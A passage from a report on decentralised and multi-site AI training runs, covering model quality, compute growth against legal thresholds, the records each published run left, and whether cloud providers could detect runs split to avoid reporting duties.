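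The newer Decoupled DiLoCo, in which no site waits for the others, did about as well. Douillard reports an average benchmark score of 64.1%, against 64.4% for ordinary training. These figures closely match a controlled comparison in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, which used a 5-billion-parameter model, 1 trillion tokens and eight learners. They do not describe the 12-billion-parameter run across four regions, for which Google has published speeds but no quality scores. The 0.3-point gap is probably noise, since the ordinarily trained model's average vision score in the same experiments ranged from 58.5% to 59.4% depending only on which hardware failures the team simulated.

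Other results from the team are more mixed. With 9 billion parameters and 141 billion tokens, the split model scored 68.0% on text, against 67.8% for the ordinary one, but 55.3% on images, against 56.2%. With 5 billion parameters and 72 billion tokens, it trailed by 2.1 points on images. More data seems to help, since a 2-billion-parameter split model was slightly behind on both kinds of test after 26 billion tokens and ahead on both after 1.3 trillion. Going from eight learners to 16 lowered a small model's image score from 37.6% to 33.6% and left its text score unchanged.

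The largest of these controlled comparisons, which used 5-billion-parameter models trained on 1 trillion tokens, took about 3 × 10²² FLOP per model. That is a sixteenth of the compute used to train Covenant-72B and less than a three-hundredth of the EU threshold. For larger models, the evidence comes from comparisons in which the models differ in other ways besides how their training was split.

### How good is Covenant-72B?

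Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with K2 and LLaMA-2-70B on seven benchmarks. Covenant-72B outscored both on MMLU and on the easier of two sets of school science questions. On the harder set it scored 56.8%, between K2's 53.8% and LLaMA-2-70B's 57.4%. It scored below both on the other four benchmarks. On HellaSwag, for example, which tests choosing a sensible continuation, it scored 80.6%, against 82.9% for K2 and 84.3% for LLaMA-2-70B.

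That is a respectable result for a model that used 13% less computation than K2 and 43% less than LLaMA-2-70B. But it does not isolate the effect of splitting, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. The three models were trained on different data, and LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023, when developers had poorer collections of web text. Covenant-72B also finished its training on 14 billion tokens of selected material, about a quarter of it instructions and another 28% code and mathematics. Lidin and colleagues suspect that data and training recipes explain why their model fell short on some tests, but these could also explain why it did well on others.

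The chat version, which was trained further on conversations, also had mixed results. It solved 63.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 79.0% for K2's chat version and 52.2% for LLaMA-2-70B's. On harder mathematics it scored highest, with 26.3% against 19.1% for K2's and 10.7% for LLaMA-2-70B's.

Total FLOP can be a poor guide to a model's quality. Psyche Consilience used nearly five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on all seven benchmarks, and its MMLU result is no better than guessing. The two models were trained with different methods and data, and the Consilience project was still under way when Lidin and colleagues tested a saved version. A compute threshold would still place it well above INTELLECT-1.

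### Idle chips and discarded work

Besides making the model slightly worse, splitting can waste chip time. Covenant-72B's peers spent 94.5% of their time computing, a clear improvement on INTELLECT-1. But anyone could join, so the organisers had to check each peer's work and use only the best. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, and the organisers used updates from only 16.9 of them.

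About 31% of the submissions therefore had no effect on the weights. Some may have been faulty or copied, and the organisers kept spare peers to replace any that left. If the rejected peers did as much computing as the others, the chips performed about 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP in total, compared with the 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP calculated from the model's size and token count. An investigator who added up the hours of every machine that took part would then overestimate the size of the run by nearly half.

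In very large clusters, splitting can waste less time than ordinary training, which has to stop whenever a chip fails. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* includes a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. With training split among eight separate learners, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work. Douillard compares this with 27% for ordinary training, but that figure assumes training cannot continue on the remaining chips after a failure. If it could, the figure would be 58%. A company with enough chips therefore has a reason to split its training even if the network is fast.

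### Can internet runs catch up?

Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that slow links would not limit these projects. INTELLECT-1 had used only two ways of saving bandwidth. Sending fewer and smaller numbers would allow a model eight times as large over the same links, and continuing to train during exchanges would roughly double the possible size again. A model eight times as large would take 64 times the computation to train, because developers normally give a larger model proportionally more data.

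Covenant-72B supports the claim about bandwidth. It had 7.2 times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1, and its chips spent less time waiting. Yet it used only eight times as much total computation, because it trained on about the same number of tokens. The network links could have supported more training, but that would have required many more chips or much more time.

Epoch AI expected the supply of chips to be the main obstacle. Since 2020 the largest decentralised runs had grown by a factor of 600,000, or about 20 times a year, while frontier runs grew about five times a year. If both trends continued, the two would meet after five and a half years, in the middle of 2031. To judge whether the faster trend could last, Epoch AI looked at how much computing power other networks had managed to gather:

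- Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins for medical research, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A network of that speed could complete a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.
- Bitcoin's miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. Their chips are useless for training AI, but the same money would buy an AI data centre that draws a gigawatt of power, enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

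Epoch AI concluded from these cases that the networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, enough for three to six more years at the current pace. The top of that range depends on people investing in AI training as heavily as they have in Bitcoin. Chips are not scarce worldwide. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, and the largest data centre held less than 2% of them. But the companies that own most of these chips can build their own efficient data centres and have little reason to join an internet run. Epoch AI therefore doubts that such runs will reach the frontier this decade.

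The 2026 evidence makes that doubt look justified. Training compute grew eightfold in the fifteen months between the reports on INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, or about fivefold a year. If it had grown 20-fold a year, Covenant-72B would have used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but they suggest that the training compute of internet projects grew only about as fast as that of frontier models.

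The starting point may also have been lower than Epoch AI thought. It estimated that Templar, the network behind Covenant-72B, had a useful speed of 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times below a frontier data centre. Lidin and colleagues' settings imply a much lower speed. In each round, each peer took 30 steps, each with 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens, for a total of 11.8 million tokens. With 16.9 contributing peers and a round every 21 minutes, the network performed about 7 × 10¹⁶ useful FLOP per second, more than 4,000 times below the same data centre. Epoch AI's range for future growth fits this lower figure better, since Folding@home's peak speed was about 35 times the lower figure but less than three times Epoch AI's estimate.

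Crossing a legal threshold is much easier than catching up with the frontier, because the threshold is fixed. If the training compute of internet runs grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B's level, they would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the spring of 2027 and 10²⁶ around the start of 2028. At fivefold growth, they would pass those levels in early 2028 and mid-2029. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would not take extraordinary hardware. About 290 peers like Covenant-72B's, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips and running at the same speed, could do it in 100 days with some 2,300 chips in total. A project that rejected as much work as Covenant-72B's did would need more.

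### Companies that link their own data centres

None of these limits applies to a company that trains across its own sites, because it already has the chips and can lay dedicated fibre between them. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks for clusters too large for one data centre to power and cool. Epoch AI gives the example of a 10-gigawatt run that could be divided among ten one-gigawatt sites. It estimates 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a one-gigawatt site, so ten could together perform about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 300 times California's threshold.

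Low-communication methods give such a company more choice of sites. In one experiment, Decoupled DiLoCo started with four learners and at times used idle chips to run up to 12 more. The total computation stayed the same, but training took 38% less time and the model was about as good. Ordinary training with the same extra chips cut the time by only 20%.

One developer renting from several clouds falls between the two cases. It can pay for thousands of chips, as a large company can, but may have only ordinary links between the clouds. It also needs only a few nodes, and splitting reduces training efficiency least when there are few nodes. In the experiments by Charles and colleagues, splitting training across four nodes raised the loss of a 10-billion-parameter model by 0.29%, which about 6% more computation would offset. If the same held at 70 billion parameters, the developer in the four-cloud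 example would need roughly 4,000 H100s instead of 3,800.

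## What trail did the published runs leave?

Prime Intellect, Covenant AI and Google have described their split training runs in enough detail to show which records each run produced and who held them. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 run admitted approved contributors, its INTELLECT-2 run opened part of the work to anyone, Covenant AI's Covenant-72B run was open to anyone, and Google used only its own data centres.

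The organisers of the three internet runs wanted to attract contributors and prove that their methods worked, so they published their weights and, for INTELLECT-1, live statistics. Their runs show what a coordinator can record. Organisers who wanted to keep a run secret would have no reason to publish anything and might keep far fewer records, so these cases are a poor guide to the trail a secret run would leave.

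### INTELLECT-1: approved contributors

Jaghouar and colleagues count 30 independent contributors, which supplied up to 14 nodes at a time in five countries on three continents. Each node had eight H100s. The run lasted 42 days, from 10 October to 22 November 2024.

Contributors came and went, so 30 of them could take turns filling 14 slots. The nodes were in at most eight data centres, so at the peak some shared a site. A cloud company that owned such a site could have had separate customer files for two contributors, with nothing in either to connect them.

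The INTELLECT-1 report thanks 26 contributors in its acknowledgements. About five are recognisable organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the research firm SemiAnalysis. Most of the others are listed by online handles. Prime Intellect presumably had some way of contacting each contributor, so its own list should be more useful than the published one. The report also includes a map of where the nodes were.

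All the nodes joined one virtual private network (VPN), supplied by the company Tailscale. A VPN is an encrypted network that runs over the public internet. A machine had to belong to the VPN before the other nodes could reach it, so the membership list would have been a second list of participants. Some connections also seem to have passed through Tailscale's infrastructure, so the company could have had records of when certain machines communicated, although the encryption would have hidden what they sent.

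Each node sent a heartbeat signal every two seconds to a master store, a small database that tracked the state of the run. A node that stayed for all 42 days would have sent about 1.8 million of them. A node that left on purpose sent a final signal, called a deathrattle, and a crashing node tried to send one too. A complete archive of these signals would show when every node joined and left, to within a few seconds. But the software needed only the latest signal from each node, so older ones survive only if someone saved them.

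Even a full archive might contain contradictions. The software used several stores in parallel, one for each group of chips that held the same part of the model. Each store could detect a failure on its own, and the engineers found it hard to keep the stores synchronized, so two stores could record different times for the same node's departure.

The program that set the order of the ring produced another useful record. Saved copies of that order would show which node sent data to which at every exchange.

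Outsiders could follow the run on a public dashboard. Prime Intellect also published the training data, the code, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Jaghouar and colleagues include a graph of how many nodes were active at each step. Some published figures are detailed enough to compare with a provider's records. The last phase of training began at step 74,700, about 80% of the way through, which implies a total of about 93,000 inner steps. At 38 minutes per hundred steps, the nodes spent about 25 of the 42 days computing. Exchanges between the nodes would account for up to five more days, and pauses and restarts probably for most of the rest.

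If a provider's billing file showed that a contributor had rented a node for all 42 days, an investigator who assumed that the chips were training the whole time would overestimate that node's computation by about 70%. The investigator could correct this error with the published record, but not with the billing file alone.

### INTELLECT-2: open workers around a trusted centre

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in that run's reinforcement learning, strangers' nodes generated attempts at mathematics and programming problems, and a central cluster that Prime Intellect trusted updated the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, including owners of consumer graphics cards.

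Joining left a trail in several places:

1. The contributor installed Prime Intellect's worker software, which checked the machine's chips, memory, storage and internet connection.
2. The software uploaded the hardware details and the machine's IP address to a database called the discovery service. It also registered the node on a ledger under a cryptographic address, a public identifier that only the holder of a matching secret key can use to sign messages.
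3. A central program, the orchestrator, found the new node and sent it a signed invitation. Once the ledger had confirmed the invitation, the node could start work.
4. The node sent heartbeats to the orchestrator, which replied with tasks. The organisers could also read the node's measurements and logs.
5. When the node had finished a batch of attempts, it uploaded them as a file. A new event on the ledger then prompted Prime Intellect's validators, the machines that checked contributed work, to examine the file.

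The ledger recorded who owned the run and what each ledger address had contributed. It worked without contributors' IP addresses, which the designers made visible only to the orchestrator to protect contributors from attacks. Only the orchestrator's records could therefore connect a ledger address to a machine on the internet.

But much of this information was temporary. Heartbeats expired automatically, and a node that missed too many of them was removed from the ledger. Many ledgers keep past transactions even after an entry is removed, but this one was part of a test network, which its operators could probably reset or shut down.

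The relay servers that passed new weights to the workers kept only the last five versions. In the faster of the two main experiments, a training round took about 22 minutes, so five versions covered roughly two hours. The relays' firewalls also kept lists of active nodes and rejected traffic from any other machine.

For each version of the weights, the training cluster calculated a SHA-256 checksum, a short code that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. Workers used it to check that they had downloaded the right file. If Prime Intellect kept the checksums, an investigator who found weights on a contributor's machine could tell which version they were, and so roughly when the contributor had downloaded them.

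Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that the orchestrator and discovery service were central points of failure. They planned to replace them with a distributed hash table, a directory whose entries are spread among the participants. The change would make the system harder to disable, but it would also remove the single place where an investigator could ask for every node's address.

### Checking strangers' work

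A contributor paid to run a 32-billion-parameter model could save money by running a smaller one instead. INTELLECT-2 used a method called TOPLOC to detect this. For each token, a model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it uses to predict the next token. The contributor's machine condensed these numbers into a short proof after every 32 tokens and sent the proofs with the text.

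A validator then ran the correct model over the finished text and compared its own hidden states with the proofs. Running the model this way is up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because the model can process all the tokens together instead of producing them one by one. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so an exact checksum would reject honest work. TOPLOC allows for these small differences but not for the larger ones caused by a different model.

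*TOPLOC* (2025) reports that its method detected every unauthorised change to the model, prompt or numerical precision in tests, with no false alarms. Each proof takes up 258 bytes, and an answer of 10,000 tokens needs about 81 kilobytes of proofs. The 4,096 answers in one round of INTELLECT-2 would need about 330 megabytes if all were that long. Saving the hidden states instead would take more than 1,000 times as much space.

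That makes it practical to archive the proofs as evidence. An investigator who had the proofs, the text and the right version of the weights could confirm years later that a given file came from a given version of the model. The proofs would reveal little about the hardware, since the method is designed to give the same result on different chips. An entry on the ledger is weaker evidence, because the validators could check a random sample of the submissions instead of all of them.

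A worker could cheat by generating text with a small model and then running the large one over it to produce valid proofs. The large model would assign very low probabilities to some of the small model's tokens, so validators also checked whether an answer contained too many improbable tokens. They confirmed that each answer had ended naturally or reached the maximum length, because a worker could save money by stopping early.

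The most useful check for tracing is the one that stopped workers from picking easy problems. The software chose each node's problems using a number called a seed:

seed = node address × step + number of submissions for that step

Suppose a node's address is 7,001 (real addresses are much longer), the run is at step 50, and there have been two submissions. The seed is 7,001 × 50 + 2 = 350,052, and it always selects the same problems from the same dataset. An investigator who found an unlabelled file of answers could try each registered address to see which one would have received those problems. The investigator would still have to link that address to a person.

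All these records cover only the last stage of the model's training. INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, an existing model whose developer holds the records of its original training.

Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster for its next large model. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports using 512 Nvidia H200 chips in 64 connected servers over two months, again starting from another company's model. One scheduler ran the jobs, and one monitoring system collected measurements from all the chips. In INTELLECT-2, the information about a contributor's hardware came from software on a machine that the contributor controlled. The comparison is useful because the company was much the same in both runs.

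### Covenant-72B: a public ledger and private storage

Covenant-72B's peers updated the weights themselves instead of relying on a trusted cluster. They coordinated through Bittensor, a blockchain that pays people for contributing computing power. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and extend together, which makes past entries very hard to alter.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, introduced Gauntlet, the system that determined whose work counted. They tested it by training a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds. Peers did not have to identify themselves. Each one set up its own online storage folder (a bucket) and published the key for reading it on the blockchain. Peers had to upload their pseudo-gradients during a short period at the end of each round, and validators ignored anything that came early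 or late.

A validator in this system has its own copy of the model. It takes a small sample of text, D, and measures how much a peer's update would improve the model's predictions:

score = loss on D before the update − loss on D after a small step along the update

If the loss falls from 2.400 to 2.398, the peer scores 0.002. These scores vary a lot from round to round, and validators in the 1.2-billion-parameter run could test only five peers per round. Gauntlet therefore ranks the peers tested in the same round and builds a long-term rating from those rankings, much as chess ratings are built from game results.

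The peers could read one another's buckets, so a lazy peer might copy someone else's update. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigned each peer its own portion of the training data every round. An honest update should improve the model more on that portion than on other text, while a copied one should show no such pattern. The validator kept a running average of the results, μ, and calculated:

peer score = μ × long-term rating

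Tests that needed less computation covered many more peers. They checked that an update had arrived on time and in the right format, and that the peer's copy of the model had not drifted too far from the validator's. For the last check, each peer sent two numbers from every block of its weights. Each failure cut μ by a quarter.

The validator then subtracted the lowest score from all the others, squared the results and divided the rewards in proportion. Two peers that were one and two points above the lowest would get a fifth and four-fifths of the rewards, rather than a third and two-thirds without squaring. This was meant to encourage people with several machines to combine them into one strong peer. If it works, the number of peers on the ledger is a better guide to the number of operators.

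### What the ledger contains

For Covenant-72B, the main records were in three places:

- On the blockchain were the peers' registrations, the details needed to reach their storage, the scores and the rewards. Anyone can read them.
- In Cloudflare's storage were the pseudo-gradients, with the time of each upload. They were far too large to put on the blockchain.
- With the validators were the measurements behind the scores and the choice of peers for each round. In the 2025 design, the validator with the largest stake, meaning the most tokens at risk if it behaved dishonestly, also told the peers where to find checkpoints.

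Lidin and colleagues used the blockchain to count the participants afterwards and found at least 70 unique peer IDs over the whole run. An average of 24.4 peers submitted work in each round. Because the blockchain is public, anyone could repeat the count without asking the organisers, whereas no cloud company makes its billing records available in this way.

They call 70 a lower bound because an ID can pass to a new owner and still be counted once. This assumes that nobody held several IDs. The 2025 paper treats people registering more than once as a real problem, and squaring the rewards discourages this but doesn't prevent it. The number of separate operators could therefore be above or below 70.

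The blockchain is good evidence that a particular key registered, received a score and earned a reward at a particular time, but much weaker evidence about the computing itself. A score is a validator's estimate, and Lidin and colleagues accept that some malicious behaviour could escape detection. Nothing on the blockchain would show what chips a peer had, where they were or who paid for them.

The pseudo-gradients could fill part of that gap. They have reliable timestamps, and the blockchain provided a common clock for deciding whether an upload was on time, so the two sets of records are easier to match up than INTELLECT-1's separate stores. They could also show which peers had shaped the final model, because each round changed the shared weights by a fixed calculation from the selected updates. Someone with the starting weights, all the selected updates and the settings for every round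 could in principle repeat those calculations without doing any training. If the result matched the released model, that would show that the updates in those buckets had produced it.

Someone has to keep the files. The run's settings imply about 5,500 rounds, and with an average of 24.4 peers each uploading about 2 GB per round, the files would total around 260 terabytes. The peers stored them in their own buckets and had little reason to keep them once a round was over. Losing a single selected update would break the chain of calculations, although an investigator could start again from a later published checkpoint.

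The software for the 1.2-billion-parameter run reduced each combined update to a direction, up or down, for every weight. Peers that had fallen behind could catch up by applying a series of these saved directions to an old checkpoint. An archive of the directions would preserve the model's history in much less space, but it would lose the individual contributions, because the software combined them before it saved the directions.

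Cloudflare may have had the broadest set of records on the people behind the run, although it supplied none of the AI chips. Every peer needed a storage bucket, and every update passed through Cloudflare's systems. If each peer opened its own account, Cloudflare would have had a customer file on each, whichever cloud or private data centre housed the chips. Those files would be no more reliable than the details the customers gave.

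*'It is decentralization theatre'* (The Block, 2026) reports that Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026 and accused the network's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of controlling it in practice. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, alleged that Steeves had suspended payments to its projects and shut down some of its infrastructure on his own authority. Steeves did not address the accusations directly.

Nobody in the dispute claimed that past entries on the blockchain had changed, and copies of it should survive one company's departure. The records outside the blockchain are less secure. An investigator who arrived after the split would need help from two organisations that no longer worked together, Cloudflare, and dozens of anonymous peers.

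### One company with many sites

When a company trains across its own data centres, the records are much less scattered, even if the sites are far apart. The eight learners in Google's Decoupled DiLoCo test were spread across the Midwest, South, West and Great Plains. They all sent their step and token counts to Google's synchroniser, and a single Google system, Pathways, allocated the machines.

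*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* also explains how the log of such a run can show the order of events at distant sites. Clocks in different places never agree perfectly, so each part of the system keeps a vector clock, a list of the latest step it has recorded for itself and for every other part, and attaches it to every message. If a learner's message lists step 120 for itself and step 118 for the synchroniser, the learner must have sent it after the synchroniser reached step 118, even if the two machines' clocks disagree.

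The same lists help Google save a consistent checkpoint of the whole run. The synchroniser saves its state and marks its next messages, and each learner saves its own state when it receives a marked message. The synchroniser also saves any messages that were still in transit. Each part writes to its own directory, but all the directories belong to Google. If the company kept these files and the log, it could match every contribution to particular chips from its own records.

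Other large companies train across sites without reducing how often the chips communicate. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building, then used more than 100,000 chips in several buildings for Llama 4. Chips in different buildings exchange gradients at every step over Meta's own network.

Meta's measurements cover that entire network. Li and colleagues report that 11.3% of the traffic moved between buildings, and that 99% of those transfers had a delay of at most 85 microseconds, compared with 40 inside a building. Meta now wants to connect regions more than 200 kilometres apart. Longer distances would make the engineering harder, but Meta would still have records from both ends of every link.

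Google has also trained its Gemini models across several sites, and OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters for GPT-4.5. Microsoft promotes its network between Azure data centres, which can carry up to 400 terabits a second, as a way to train one model across multiple regions. If a developer rented all its sites from Microsoft, Microsoft could still add up the chip-hours for the whole run.

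### Does the fullest record move to the coordinator?

In INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2, the coordinator, Prime Intellect, could know which nodes were active, when they joined and what they contributed. A compute provider could know this only for the nodes on its own machines. But the provider would know who had paid and what hardware it had really supplied, while Prime Intellect had to rely partly on handles, cryptographic addresses and reports from contributors' machines. An investigator would want both sets of records, starting with Prime Intellect's because they show which providers to ask.

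Covenant-72B fits the idea less well because its records were spread across the blockchain, the validators, Cloudflare and the peers, whereas Prime Intellect could collect such records in one place. The public records make it unusually easy to count peers and follow payments, but no organisation had to keep a list of names. In the company runs, the coordinator is also the compute provider, so splitting the training doesn't move the records to another organisation.

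Where the fullest record does move, it may also become easier to lose. Cloud companies keep billing records for years because they need them for tax and accounting. A coordinator collects heartbeats and link speeds to keep a run going and may not need them an hour later. In the table, the five-version limit, the expiry of heartbeats and Google Cloud's billing period come from published documents. The other lifetimes are estimates based on each record's purpose.

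| Run | Record | Holder | Likely lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Weights, checkpoints, data and code | Public | As long as someone hosts a copy |
| INTELLECT-1 | Contributors' contact details | Prime Intellect | Probably years, if it kept its correspondence |
| INTELLECT-1 | VPN membership | Prime Intellect and Tailscale | Unknown |
| INTELLECT-1 | Heartbeats and link speeds | Prime Intellect | Seconds or minutes unless saved |
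| INTELLECT-2 | Registrations and contributions | Ledger on a test network | Until the operators reset or close the network |
| INTELLECT-2 | IP addresses and hardware details | Prime Intellect | At least while a node was active |
| INTELLECT-2 | Heartbeats | Prime Intellect | Short, because they expire automatically |
| INTELLECT-2 | Weights sent to workers | Relay servers | Last five versions, or about two hours |
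| INTELLECT-3 | Chip measurements and job records | Prime Intellect | Unknown |
| Covenant-72B | Registrations, scores and rewards | Bittensor blockchain | As long as anyone keeps a full copy |
| Covenant-72B | Pseudo-gradients | Peers' buckets at Cloudflare | Until the peer deletes them or closes the account |
| Covenant-72B | Detailed test results | Validators | Up to each validator |
| Google's test | Event log and checkpoints | Google | Up to Google |
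| Any run on rented chips | Customer and payment records | Each compute provider | Years; typically at least five at Google Cloud |

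## What does each provider see of a split run, and can the pieces be joined?

An investigator who cannot get the coordinator's records has to work from the compute providers' files, each of which covers only part of the run. Doubling the training text in the four-cloud example to 30 trillion tokens brings the run to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the European Union's threshold. But each cloud, supplying about 1,900 H100s for 90 days, performs only 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the threshold.

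The EU's AI Act counts all the computation used to train a model, so the developer has the same duties whether it rents from one cloud or four. But Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to check the figures developers report. The providers' files are among the few records that could contradict a false report, and splitting the run makes each file less useful.

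### Size, purpose and connection

Most obviously, each provider sees only a fraction of the run's compute. INTELLECT-1 took 6 × 10²² FLOP and had 30 contributors, so the average contribution was 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. One server with eight H100s could do that in about two weeks, and few cloud companies would find such a rental unusual. The real shares were probably uneven, and one company may have hosted several contributors.

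Losing information about INTELLECT-1's total size made no legal difference, because the whole run was about 170 times below the EU's threshold and 1,700 times below California's. It would matter under stricter rules, such as the proposed international agreement described in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), which would monitor runs above 10²² FLOP. INTELLECT-1 as a whole was above that level, but its average contributor was well below it.

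A provider may also find it harder to tell that its piece of a run is training. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that the simplest clue is the size of the order, because in 2024 few customers had any reason to ask for tens of thousands of AI chips. An order for 1,900 chips is a weaker clue, and an order for eight is almost no clue. Ansari adds that software for classifying workloads becomes less accurate when several providers share a run, but gives no figure.

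This loss may be small where providers collect readings from each chip. Between exchanges, a DiLoCo node takes ordinary training steps, and Rahman and Tajdari could recognise training even on a single chip. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise, because most nodes only generate text.

A provider cannot see that other pieces belong to the same run. For INTELLECT-1, this missing connection mattered more than the small size of each piece. An investigator with every provider's files but without Prime Intellect's list of contributors would have had a few dozen small rentals and no obvious reason to link them. Rahman warns that even after finding one site, a regulator might be unable to prove that it was part of a larger run.

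### From split deposits to split computation

Compute structuring means splitting or altering a computation so that no part of it triggers a reporting duty. The term comes from banking. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in one day. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes how customers responded by splitting large sums across accounts or days.

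To deal with this, US law requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in a day. The law also makes it a crime to split transactions to avoid the report.

Egan and Heim write that regulators did not enforce the reporting duty from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Then the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and both reporting and customers' attempts to avoid it rose sharply.

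The comparison has limits because a bank adds up only the transactions it handles itself, including those at its branches. If a customer spreads deposits over four banks, each may see a total of $10,000 or less, although the customer is still breaking the law. The same problem arises when one developer rents from four cloud providers.

Banks also have an easier task than compute providers because every dollar counts towards the limit, whatever it is for. A bank does not have to show that two deposits belong to one scheme. A compute threshold applies to a single model, so whoever adds up a customer's chip-hours also has to work out which of them went into the same model. A customer that trains five unrelated models may use an enormous amount of computation without any of the models reaching the threshold.

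### How Seferis and Fist would add up the pieces

Seferis and Fist propose a method that first finds workloads that might be training, then adds together those that could belong to one run. It covers workloads that run in sequence, each continuing from the weights the last one saved, and workloads that run at the same time and exchange updates. It also has to deal with training disguised as other work.

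Their argument depends on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host a frontier training run.
2. Providers can record each workload's hardware, duration, energy use, link speeds and data volumes without seeing the customer's code or data.
3. Providers can carry out KYC checks, so they know who is behind each workload.
4. Providers report large workloads, and the customers running them, to one another or to a central body. The reports can use an ID in place of the customer's name.
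5. Developers want their models within a reasonable time. A large run typically takes about 100 days, and Seferis and Fist assume that nobody would accept more than about 18 months. If an evader needs three years or more, they consider the method a success, because the model would be outdated by the time it was finished.

In the first stage, the software classifies a workload as training if the customer declares it to be. Otherwise, it compares three measurements with set thresholds: total computation, computation per second, and the speed of the links between servers. A workload that reaches all three thresholds counts as training, one that reaches one or two counts as possible training, and one that reaches none counts as something else.

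Seferis and Fist make this stage cautious because they consider a missed training run worse than an unnecessary inspection. They also argue that disguising a run can only add activity to the workload. The run still has to do all its computing, so its measurements cannot fall below what the training requires.

The second stage takes everything from one customer that might be training. For every period between the start of the first workload and the end of the last, the software looks for workloads that follow one another, workloads that run in parallel and exchange more than a set amount of data, and combinations of the two. For each group it calculates:

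total computation = FLOP of workload 1 + FLOP of workload 2 + …

average speed = total computation / combined duration

If either figure reaches its threshold, the customer is due for an inspection. The table gives the rules for setting the thresholds and the results of applying them to the four-cloud run, with each cloud processing 4 million tokens per step, as in the earlier example.

| Threshold | Rule | Value for the example |
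|---|---|---|
| Total computation, first stage | A hundredth of the legal threshold | 10²³ FLOP |
| Total computation, second stage | The legal threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Speed | Low enough that a run at the legal threshold would take at least three years | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or about 500 H100s |
| Links between servers | Comparable to the best current links between chips | Depends on the hardware |
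| Data exchanged between workloads | Model size × number of updates, reduced by a few orders of magnitude | About 260 terabytes, if reduced a thousandfold |

The first-stage limit on total computation is low because several workloads may add up to one large run. Seferis and Fist see no need to lower the speed threshold for this reason, so they would use the same one in both stages.

Seferis and Fist note that the method would fail if developers could train parts of a model almost independently and combine them at the end, because the workloads would exchange too little data for the second stage to connect them. Some researchers have reported success with this kind of training, but only on models far smaller than frontier models. Detection would be even harder if each part could also be small. They recommend that governments watch for such advances, which might make it necessary to build checks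 into the chips.

### Trying the method on three runs

In theory, the method works for the four-cloud run. Each cloud's share is far above the first-stage limit of 10²³ FLOP. With rounds of 100 steps and 8-bit pseudo-gradients, each cloud sends almost 2,000 terabytes over the whole run, so the software connects the four workloads and detects that their combined compute exceeds the EU's threshold.

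But the result depends on the data threshold. With compression like Covenant-72B's and rounds of 30 steps, each cloud would send only about 120 terabytes. Uploads alone would reveal the connection only if the threshold were one ten-thousandth of ordinary training traffic, rather than one thousandth. Seferis and Fist had a 500-fold reduction in communication in mind and argued that even a reduction of 1,000-fold or more would leave a detectable amount. That still seems right for a run of this size, but the margin has shrunk.

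The table also shows how the method would handle INTELLECT-1 and a future open run that just reaches the EU's threshold with 290 peers like Covenant-72B's.

| Run | Total FLOP | Average share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer on four clouds | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | Inspection |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | 2 × 10²¹ | No inspection |
| Open run with 290 peers | 10²⁵ | 3.4 × 10²² | No inspection |

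The result for INTELLECT-1 is correct because the run was below the threshold, but the result for the open run is a miss. Even if every peer honestly declared that it was training, the second stage would never combine the peers' work, because it handles each customer ID separately. Seferis and Fist expect each part of a split frontier run to be large enough to stand out. That is reasonable for one company using a few clouds, but it may not be true of a community project.

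An open run would probably be easy to find in other ways, such as through a public blockchain like Covenant-72B's or the organisers' own announcements. The method could also group workloads by the data they exchange instead of by customer, but then every provider would have to record where its customers' data went, because the data volumes in the second assumption would not be enough. In Covenant-72B, the providers would have seen only traffic with Cloudflare's storage and would have needed Cloudflare's records to connect the peers.

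### How much of this has anyone tested?

Seferis and Fist have not tested their argument on real cloud data. They mention that some providers have published workload records, but say these do not represent frontier training. Their claim that providers already collect most of the necessary measurements comes from *Governing Through the Cloud*, which Fist co-wrote, so the two papers are not independent support for it.

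Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a single provider could recognise training on its own machines. They point out that the whole defence against structuring fails if providers cannot do this. When they withheld one kind of disguised training at a time from the classifier, it still caught at least 98% of the disguised workloads on servers with several chips. Its weakest results, 43% to 87%, came when the person designing the disguise had studied an earlier version of the classifier.

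But these experiments used at most eight data-centre chips at once and about 117 chip-hours in total, while the four-cloud run would take more than 16 million chip-hours. The experiments also did not test matching workloads at different providers, which is what an investigator of a split run most needs to do.

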